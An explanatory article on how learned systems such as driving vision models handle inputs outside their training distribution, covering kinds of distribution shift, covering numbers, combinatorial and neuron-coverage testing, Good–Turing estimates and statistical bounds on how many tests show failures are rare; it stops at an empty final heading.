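# Robustness of learned systems to inputs outside their training distribution, and whether statistical testing can cover them

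## What is an input outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a learned system still performs acceptably on inputs unlike its training data. A learned system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from fitting to data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Speech recognisers, chatbots, programs that read X-rays and the vision software in self-driving cars are examples. Developers fit these systems to a finite sample, and people then use them on inputs the sample did not contain. Regulators and buyers would like tests to show beforehand that a system will handle such inputs acceptably. A common reply is that no test can show this, because the space of unseen inputs is too large to cover statistically.

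Testing matters more for learned systems than for ordinary software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses automatic braking as an example. In a conventional system, the designer decides how the car responds to each radar and speed reading, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. In a learned system, nobody has made those decisions explicitly, so reviewers have no list of intended responses to check.

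An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution makes impossible or very improbable. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in the process that produced the training data. For example, suppose a camera system learns to find cars, pedestrians and traffic signs only from pictures taken by a fleet of cars driving around certain cities in daylight. A picture of a snow-covered junction at midnight would be out-of-distribution for this system. Tomorrow's noon picture of a familiar street will differ in its pixels from every training picture, but it is still within the training distribution because the same process often produces pictures like it. The deployment distribution is the corresponding set of probabilities for the place and time of actual use, and any difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift.

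Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found in *ACDC* that most prominent driving datasets consist mainly of clear daytime images, and that systems trained on such images perform much worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

Engineers express performance as a failure rate, the probability of an unacceptable outcome per input, mile, hour or episode of use. The number depends heavily on the unit. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would have to classify 99.999997% of them correctly to make only one error per thousand hours, a target aviation sets for low-risk systems. People have to judge which outcomes are unacceptable. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that plain accuracy counts one error whether a car's vision system misclassifies a can on the street or a pedestrian.

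### What a held-out test predicts

The standard way to estimate a failure rate is a held-out test. Developers set aside some of the data before training, fit the system to the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. If the held-out examples are a random draw from the training distribution, their error rate approaches the true error rate on that distribution as their number grows, for the same reason that a large random poll approaches the opinion of the population. The system cannot score well by memorising these examples, because it was never fitted to them.

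That reasoning applies only to pictures the training distribution produces. Two detectors could give identical outputs on every daytime picture, even if one also works at night and the other reports an empty road whenever it is dark. A held-out test on daytime pictures would give them the same score, however many pictures it used. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) notes that held-out accuracy assumes identical training and deployment distributions, and that real use often violates this assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the assumption a contract. Low error in training implies low error elsewhere only if some further relation between the two settings holds, and somebody has to state and defend that relation.

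### Kinds of distribution shift

The terms for these differences are fairly old. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, opens with a chapter by Amos Storkey that treats changes in the inputs, changes in how often each answer occurs, and biased sampling as separate problems. For testing, it is useful to distinguish familiar inputs in new proportions, inputs that never occurred before, and a changed relation between input and correct answer.

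New proportions are the mildest case. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, describe the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or times of day, and call a change in the mixing weights a subpopulation shift. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

failure rate = (share of domain 1 × failure rate in domain 1) + (share of domain 2 × failure rate in domain 2) + …

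Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 daytime pictures and in 20 of 1,000 night pictures. If 5% of the test pictures are taken at night, the measured miss rate is 1.95 per 1,000. In a taxi fleet that does half its driving at night, the same detector's miss rate would be 10.5 per 1,000. A tester who had recorded the daytime and night rates separately could have calculated the fleet's rate in advance.

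The mix of conditions in a test set can change which of two systems scores higher. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compares two object detectors, one trained on 5,000 clear-weather daytime driving images and the other on the same images plus 5,000 taken at night. The metric is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On a test set of 1,000 day images and 100 night images, the day-only detector scored slightly higher than the other, 0.467 against 0.462. When more real night images were added to the test set, the day-only detector scored lower, 0.427 against 0.443.

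Inputs that never occurred before are harder to reason about because no held-out image gives direct evidence about them. Koh and colleagues call this setting domain generalization, and give the example of a tumour detector trained at some hospitals and used at another. Night is such a domain for the day-only driving detector, whose score fell from 0.526 on day images to 0.354 on night images. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one mechanism behind such drops, the shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. A daytime detector might, for example, have learned to rely on the dark shadow under a car.

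Night pictures are also harder than daytime ones, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole fall. The detector that Hashemi and colleagues trained on both conditions still dropped from 0.517 by day to 0.411 at night. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) offer a cleaner comparison in *BDD100K*, the driving dataset behind both experiments, because they trained each detector on the same number of images, 30,000. On a stricter version of the score, out of 100, their daytime detector got 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other hours. A detector trained on those other hours got only 25.3 there, so training on the right conditions recovered 1.7 of the 7 points lost.

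A distribution shift is a reason to test a system, but knowing that a shift exists does little to predict the result, because some shifts don't reduce performance. In the same study, a detector trained on city streets scored higher outside the city (26.5) than a detector trained there (24.3). Koh and colleagues also list driving images from new locations among the shifts that caused no drop in performance.

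In the remaining kind of shift, the input stays the same but the correct answer changes. If a car moves from a city that permits right turns on red to one that forbids them, the same image of a junction calls for a different action. Researchers usually call this concept shift, and they use covariate shift for cases where the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in symbols, with x for the input and y for the correct answer. Covariate shift changes P(x) but keeps P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, while concept shift changes P(y | x).

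No system can be robust to every change of this last kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that if the new relation reverses every answer in a yes-or-no task, a system that was always right becomes always wrong on the same inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) draws the same conclusion for any method that learns from examples. Robustness therefore means robustness to some stated range of changes.

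The distinction between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y | x) also fails for deployment inputs that had zero probability in training, where it would be most useful. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the training relation P(y | x) is not determined on such inputs. Any value is consistent with the training distribution, so whether the relation changed there has no answer. They instead match each deployment input with nearby training inputs, using the matching that minimizes the total distance, and compare the values of y across the matched pairs. This gives a definite number, but it depends on the chosen measure of distance.

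All of this concerns natural novelty, where new inputs arise from weather, geography or the passage of time, regardless of what the system gets wrong. An adversary searches for inputs that cause failures and presents them on purpose, for example by designing a sticker that makes the camera misread a stop sign. If one picture in a trillion fools the detector, natural driving may never produce it, but an attacker who finds it can produce it every day. A buyer can therefore learn about the risk from natural novelty from a failure rate measured on random samples, but very little about the risk from an attacker.

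### A matter of degree and of description

Koh and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between new proportions and new domains, because a domain can be present in the training data at a very low frequency. For example, a dataset with three night pictures in a million includes night only in a technical sense. Performance also tends to change gradually. In Lohn's experiments, accuracy fell without a sudden drop as inputs moved further from the training data.

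Researchers also disagree about what the term covers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that some reserve "out-of-distribution" for entirely new classes of object, while others include changes of style or setting. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings and warn that progress on one may be mistaken for progress on all of them. An experiment in *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) shows how an input can be familiar in some ways and unfamiliar in others. It tested image classifiers on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, which was not among the classes they had learned. The lines and petals may well have resembled things in the training pictures. The classifiers assigned the images many unrelated labels. This fits the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*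 (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect estimate of how probable inputs are cannot reliably identify the out-of-distribution ones. Any exact picture has a negligible probability, so inputs have to be compared by probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale used to describe them. The densities therefore change with the scale. Suppose that in some driving data the density of scenes lit at 10 lux, a street under lamps, is 0.0001 per lux, and at 10,000 lux, a bright day, 0.00005 per lux. The dim scene looks twice as typical. Describing brightness by its natural logarithm multiplies each density by the brightness in lux, which gives 0.001 and 0.5. The dim scene now looks 500 times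 less typical, although the scenes and the information about them are unchanged. The paper proves that a suitable change of description can give every input the same density or reverse the ranking.

The probability of a whole set of inputs, such as all scenes between 5 and 20 lux, stays the same when the scale changes. "Night driving is out-of-distribution" is therefore meaningful once somebody has defined night driving. People choose the categories, so what counts as unfamiliar depends on their choice.

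### When the system's own actions choose its inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of labelled examples. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment, which may be a simulator or the physical world. At each step the agent receives an observation and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single drive or game.

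A policy also determines which situations come next. A detector that only labels pictures does not affect the next picture, but a policy that steers a car does. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next view of the road may be one that no training drive contained. The policy may respond poorly to that view and take the car somewhere even less familiar. The deployment distribution therefore depends partly on the system under test, and updating the policy changes it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a policy can reach situations its data cover badly even when the environment has not changed. It treats this as a gap in the data, separate from changes in the starting conditions, the observations, the execution of the agent's actions, the environment's response or the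 rewards.

### What "covering" the input space can mean

Literally, covering the space means testing every possible input. The claim that the space is too large then means that there are more possible pictures than anyone could ever run. This is the natural reading of Tamang and colleagues' statement that it is impractical to address all real-world test cases.

Statistical coverage requires much less, only enough randomly sampled tests to bound the failure rate at a stated confidence level, such as 95% confidence that the camera system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. In this sense, the claim is that no practical number of samples would support a useful bound. The size of the input space does not settle this, because the number of tests needed depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out, just as a pollster needs no bigger sample for a bigger country. But the bound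 holds only for the distribution the samples came from. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still object that nobody can sample next winter's roads today. Lohn identifies roughly this difficulty, that testers often do not understand the range of inputs well.

Coverage by kind means running at least one test, or a set number, for every listed type or combination of conditions, such as night, rain, or night with rain. Rostamzadeh and colleagues urge something similar, borrowing from software engineers, who write tests for corner cases however rare they are. Hashemi and colleagues use the term semantic coverage, and they call exhaustive evaluation intractable for conditions of this sort, not for individual images. Intractable here means that the list is too long to work through, or that nobody can complete it. Its length depends on where the system is used. Tan and colleagues observe that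 a cleaning robot in a park meets weather, seasons and rough ground that one in an apartment does not. Yu and colleagues tag their driving images by six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day. That makes 108 combinations, which is few enough to test every one, but a condition such as flooding gets its own test only if somebody has listed it.

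## How large is the space of possible inputs, and can it be covered kind by kind?

Testing every possible input is infeasible even for very small images. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 different sequences of 1,000 tokens. A computer that ran a billion tests a second for a hundred years would complete only about 3 × 10^18 tests.

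These counts are a poor guide to how much testing a system needs. Almost all of those images are random speckle that no camera will ever record. Many of the others are near-duplicates, since changing one of the 3,072 numbers by a single step gives a different image that looks the same to people and usually gets the same answer from the system. A kitchen scale accepts infinitely many weights, but a handful of test weights is enough to check it because its error changes only slightly between nearby weights. For a learned system, the corresponding question is how many tests are needed for every input to be close to one of them.

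### Covering numbers and dimension

Mathematicians answer this with the covering number of a set, the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the set. A ball is everything within distance ε of its centre. If the system behaved the same way throughout each ball, one test at each centre would be enough.

A line of length 1 needs ten balls of radius 0.05, since each covers a stretch of 0.1. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the balls in a square are smaller squares, and a square with sides of length 1 needs 10 × 10 = 100 of them. A cube needs 1,000, and a cube in d dimensions needs 10^d. For balls of radius ε, the number grows as (1/ε)^d, so halving ε doubles the number of tests on a line but multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. The small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Dividing the range of each of its numbers into a dark half and a bright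 half gives 2^3072 balls, about 10^925.

The tester also has to know how small ε must be. Attackers have often fooled a classifier with pictures that are a tiny distance from ones it classifies correctly, so the balls may have to be very small.

The usual reply is that natural data occupy far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. Suppose somebody photographs a parked car from points on a circle around it. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but the camera's angle determines all of them. The possible photographs therefore form a closed curve, and with 360 tests, one per degree, no photograph would be more than half a degree from a tested one. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables that can describe the data, here one, and it replaces d in the exponent.

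This makes the problem much smaller, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, five variables need 100,000 tests and twenty need 10^20. A real street has many variables, such as the height of the sun, the wetness of the road, and the position, direction and clothing of each pedestrian.

### Points outside the convex hull

People sometimes argue that the space is too large to cover on the grounds that new data fall outside the convex hull of the training set. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation, which they expect to be less reliable. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti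 and LeCun, 2021) argues that practically every new point falls outside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions.

Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that, when points are drawn uniformly from a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them. That threshold is about 10^13 points for 100 dimensions and about 10^459 for 3,072. This is because high-dimensional volume lies mostly near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The share of a ball's volume in the outermost 1% of its radius is 1 − 0.99^d, which is 2% in two dimensions, 63% in 100 and more than 99.99% in 1,000. Nearly every point is therefore extreme in some direction, and few lie between the others.

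Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues found that, in three standard image collections, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. They then repeated the test with random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes from each image. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 90% of test images lay inside the hull on ten features, 26% on twenty and 1% on thirty. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that images fall outside the hull in a space of 64 features, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as limited.

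This result holds even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. Balestriero and colleagues constructed data along a curve that bends through many dimensions but can be described by a single variable. New points on the curve fell outside the hull unless the number of training points grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. In the simplest case, a circle, no point is a weighted average of other points on the circle, so a new point always lies outside the hull, however many points came before.

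But if 360 points are evenly spaced on the same circle, every other point is within half a degree of one of them. A point can lie outside the hull and still be very close to a tested point, so the hull result does not show that covering the data is impossible. Nor does it show that systems will fail on new points. The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, and networks classify such images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance.

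### Testing combinations of conditions

A tester can avoid measuring distances between pictures by listing the conditions that matter and testing combinations of them. Suppose the list for a car's vision system has 20 conditions, such as weather, light, road surface and traffic, each with four values. There are 4^20 full combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^12. Testing them all at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years.

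Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every combination of a few conditions instead of every combination of all of them. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show how it works with three on-off switches. The same pattern fits a car that can drive by day or night, on dry or wet roads, in the city or the country. That gives eight combinations, but four drives are enough to include every pair of values:

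| Drive | Light | Road | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | city |
| 2 | day | wet | country |
| 3 | night | dry | country |
| 4 | night | wet | city |

The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and if each condition has four values, each pair has 16 combinations, which makes 3,040 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all 20 conditions and so covers 190 pairs of values. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and in practice some overlap is unavoidable. The Colbourn tables, long the standard record of the smallest known test sets of this kind, give 28 tests for up to 24 four-valued conditions (Grömping, 2026, *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*), so 28 tests are enough to cover all 3,040 pairs of values. Forty tests are enough for up to 133 such conditions.

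Kuhn and colleagues explain that, in general, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t log n, where n is the number of conditions, v the number of values each can take, and t the number of conditions in each combination to be covered. Adding conditions requires few extra tests because n appears only inside a logarithm, but increasing t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. For ten conditions with four values each, covering every combination of values for any three conditions takes 151 tests. Covering them all with randomly chosen tests would take more than 900.

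#### Do failures come from only a few conditions?

A set of tests that covers all pairs will catch a failure that needs night and rain together, but it may miss one that needs night, rain, a tunnel exit and a motorcycle. The method therefore relies on most failures depending on only a few variables. Kuhn and colleagues support this assumption with failure reports from several systems. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by an interaction of at most the stated number of variables.

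| Variables involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Covering only pairs would therefore have missed 3% of the failures in the medical devices and 38% in the network security software. No failure needed more than six variables, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues had noted in an earlier article (2009) that no fault requiring seven had yet appeared.

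These are all conventional programs, and it is doubtful that the pattern carries over to learned systems. One explanation Kuhn and colleagues consider is that programs contain few complicated branching conditions. In a sample of 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network has no comparable branches, because each output usually depends on every pixel. To find out whether the pattern holds for learned systems, someone would have to collect their failures and count the conditions involved in each.

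Even for conventional software, the pattern may weaken as a product matures. Kuhn and colleagues point out that once developers remove the simple failures, the remaining ones may involve more variables. This matters most for a system that has to be very safe, because its developers will already have fixed most of the failures that a simple test would find.

#### One test per combination

In conventional software, a combination of settings often specifies the input completely, so repeating the test gives the same result. But "night, wet, city" describes an enormous number of different pictures, and a detector can succeed on one and fail on another. In a set of 28 tests, each of the four lighting values appears about seven times. The detector imagined earlier, which misses a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 night pictures, would pass all seven night tests 87% of the time.

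The remedy is to test each combination many times with different pictures. Repeating the set of 28 tests 100 times takes 2,800 tests and covers every pair of values at least 100 times. A detector that failed on 5% of pictures with night and fog would have less than a 1% chance of passing every test that includes that pair.

#### What the list leaves out

Repetition does not help with conditions that nobody listed, such as the flooded road mentioned earlier. Standards that require vendors to test listed scenarios have the same weakness. Kuhn and colleagues describe this problem in ordinary software, where a program runs for months without trouble, then gains many new users and begins to fail because some of their records contain combinations of values that had never occurred before.

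The tester also has to divide continuous quantities into a few values. Light might become "day", "dusk", "lit night" and "dark night". If a camera fails only when the sun is within five degrees of the horizon and directly ahead, tests labelled "dusk" may all miss the failure. Finer divisions raise v and require more tests. For combinations of three conditions, going from four values per condition to eight multiplies the number of tests by about eight.

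### Coverage measured inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid a human list by measuring how much of the network itself the tests exercise. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, which typically executes the same lines on every input. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the network's small computing units. It combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. For a chosen threshold t,

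neuron coverage = (number of neurons that at least one test raises above t) / (number of neurons)

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. A daytime picture raises 300 of them above the threshold, and a night picture raises 350, including 200 of the same ones. Together, the pictures cover 450 of the 1,000 neurons, or 45%. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

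*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several later, finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of activations in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts how often tests push a neuron above or below that range. The second comes closest to detecting unfamiliar inputs, though a neuron can leave its usual range on a picture that the system handles correctly.

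The evidence that these measures indicate good testing is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) cites research that found little correlation between neuron coverage and test-set quality. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports Sun, Huang and Kroening's finding that tests covering every neuron are easy to find, even for a network that trivial attacks can fool.

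That last result is not surprising, because neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 possible patterns of neurons above and below the threshold, and a few tests can raise each neuron above it once while producing only a few of those patterns. In combinatorial testing terms, neuron coverage has t = 1. Sun and colleagues proposed criteria that consider how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, which is closer to covering pairs. Even so, the analogy with code is doubtful. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats the usual justification, that tests are more likely to find a faulty statement if they execute more statements. But a faulty statement is in one place in a program and usually causes an error when it runs, whereas a network's mistake generally comes from many neurons together,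 each of which may work well on other pictures.

A test generator can also raise neuron coverage with pictures that no camera would record. Dola and colleagues observe in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) that the generators they reviewed did not check whether their inputs followed the training distribution.

Input distribution coverage, described in *TEASMA* (2023), uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each training input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Ideally, each number corresponds to one feature, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke. The method divides the range of each number into sections, then applies combinatorial testing to measure what share of the combinations of sections the tests reach. This connects coverage to features of the input without requiring people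 to list them.

However, the autoencoder learns its features from the training data, so input distribution coverage can reveal that tests have neglected rare combinations of those features, but not that they omit something the training data also lack. *TEASMA* notes that the autoencoder's compressed description is usable only for inputs from the same distribution. If all the training pictures show daylight, no section represents night, and a set of tests can reach full coverage without one night picture.

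CIT4DNN, included in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), applies combinatorial testing to compressed descriptions of inputs to generate diverse and rare test cases. Hashemi and colleagues' 2026 work on semantic coverage instead uses conditions that people can name, such as night. Coverage measures may be more useful for finding failures than for deciding when testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues, for example, based a measure on the pattern of activations across a whole layer and found that using it to guide changes to test inputs exposed more varied errors.

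### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

No list can be checked directly for omissions, but a tester can estimate how often unlisted kinds will turn up. The probability that the next input is of a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

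Removing each observation from the record in turn shows why the formula works. If no remaining observation is of the same kind, the removed one would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when its kind occurs once in the full record, so the fraction of observations that would have been surprises is the fraction in the formula.

Suppose a fleet of cars drives a million miles, and engineers label each mile by the most unusual thing in it. They find 400 kinds, of which 50 occur exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 50/1,000,000, so the engineers should expect a new kind about every 20,000 miles. They do not need to know how many kinds exist to make this estimate. If every kind they found had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, though unseen kinds could still exist.

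The estimate assumes that future miles come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and it depends on how finely people divide inputs into kinds. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case. If engineers label this "child near the road", the fleet has met it many times. If the label also includes the raincoat, boots and reflections, it is new, but with labels that detailed almost every mile would be new too. The useful way to divide inputs is by what makes the system fail, which engineers often discover only after a failure.

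#### A long tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues that there may be too many rare kinds of input for developers to find and address one at a time. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and each complete a billion miles of testing.

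Suppose two cars each encounter a surprise once per million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, so with luck the developers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, and testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Seeing half the kinds would take about 69 billion miles of testing, and fixing that half would only double the distance.

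Koopman leaves open whether real roads resemble the second case. In his slides, he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the statistical term for when very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of all events. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, says only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicles and fixing the failures that occur.

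Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which case applies. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, probably none would occur exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur exactly once and about five would occur twice, so the estimate would be 990/1,000, or 99%. Developers who keep a record of surprises can therefore tell whether fixing individual ones is likely to help, provided they can agree on which surprises are of the same kind.

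If the tail is long, Koopman's summary recommends other measures: using recorded surprises to imagine wider classes of unusual situations, making the car robust to novelty, and enabling it to detect unfamiliar situations. A long tail interferes much less with measuring the failure rate. Both cars have about 1,000 surprises on record, so their developers can estimate the rate of one surprise per million miles about equally well, even though the second car's developers have never seen 99% of the kinds of surprise that produce it.

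## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. A randomly drawn test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures would take extraordinary luck. A tester who wants 95% confidence finds the value of p at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time, and rules out anything higher. For any confidence level C, that value satisfies

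(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n. At 99% it is 4.6/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a camera system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 randomly drawn pictures of pedestrians and no misses. If the system misses a few, the tester can still show this by using more pictures. With one miss in n pictures, the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.7/n, so the test needs 47,000 pictures. With two misses, the bound is 6.3/n, so it needs 63,000.

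The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so a huge space does not by itself make statistical coverage impossible. A sample of 30,000 pictures is enough whether the camera records 32 pixels across or 4,000, because random sampling draws each kind of picture as often as it occurs in use. The table shows how the amount of testing needed grows with the rarity of the failure and the length of each test.

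| Failure rate to rule out | Passing tests needed | Time at one test per second | Time at one test per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 340,000 years |

### One failure in a billion hours

The bottom row matters in practice because aviation engineers conventionally aim for fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

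NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical shortcut avoids this. The most tempting shortcut is redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Testing 100 copies of each program can establish that rate in about four months. If the programs fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is well inside the target. But if one failure in a thousand affects both programs, perhaps because both teams misunderstood the same awkward case, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times more often than the target allows.

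In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that showing joint failures are rarer than one in a billion hours still takes three billion hours of testing. The same argument applies to learned systems. For example, two detectors trained on the same daytime pictures would both be weak at night.

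In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined other kinds of evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Developers can extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as they fix faults, point to similar products with good records, or cite a careful development process. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this evidence supports only modest claims, far short of 10^-9.

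If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure, the probability that the system will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next year, on this evidence alone. Anyone much more confident than that must have had good reason for confidence before the test began.

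### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such reasons with test results. The tester states a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and then uses the results to update those probabilities. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below the target. The 95% confidence of the zero-failure bound means only that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass at most 5% of the time.

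The difficulty is that nobody can honestly state a complete prior for a complicated system. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues helped to develop, requires much less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than ε." Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above the target rate p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. With θ for the assessor's initial probability (here 0.9), n passing tests give

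odds that the rate meets the target = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

In the camera example, the target is one miss in 10,000. If ε is one in a million, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the miss rate is at most ε needs about 7,500 passing tests to become 95% sure that the system meets the target. One who starts out 50% sure needs 29,700, almost the same as the zero-failure bound, and one who starts out only 10% sure needs 52,000. An assessor with weak prior knowledge can therefore need more tests than the zero-failure bound.

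A single miss would raise the number of tests the first assessor needs to at least 54,000 in total. A miss is about 100 times more probable if the failure rate is just above the target than if it is one in a million, so it would cut the odds in favor of the lower rate by a factor of 100.

The method also confirms Littlewood and Strigini's pessimism about extreme targets. Somebody who is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 100 billion hours would still need about 86,000 years of testing to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Prior knowledge greatly reduces the testing needed only if it is almost enough to justify the claim without testing. Such knowledge is especially hard to obtain for a learned system, because reviewers have no list of intended responses to examine.

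### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

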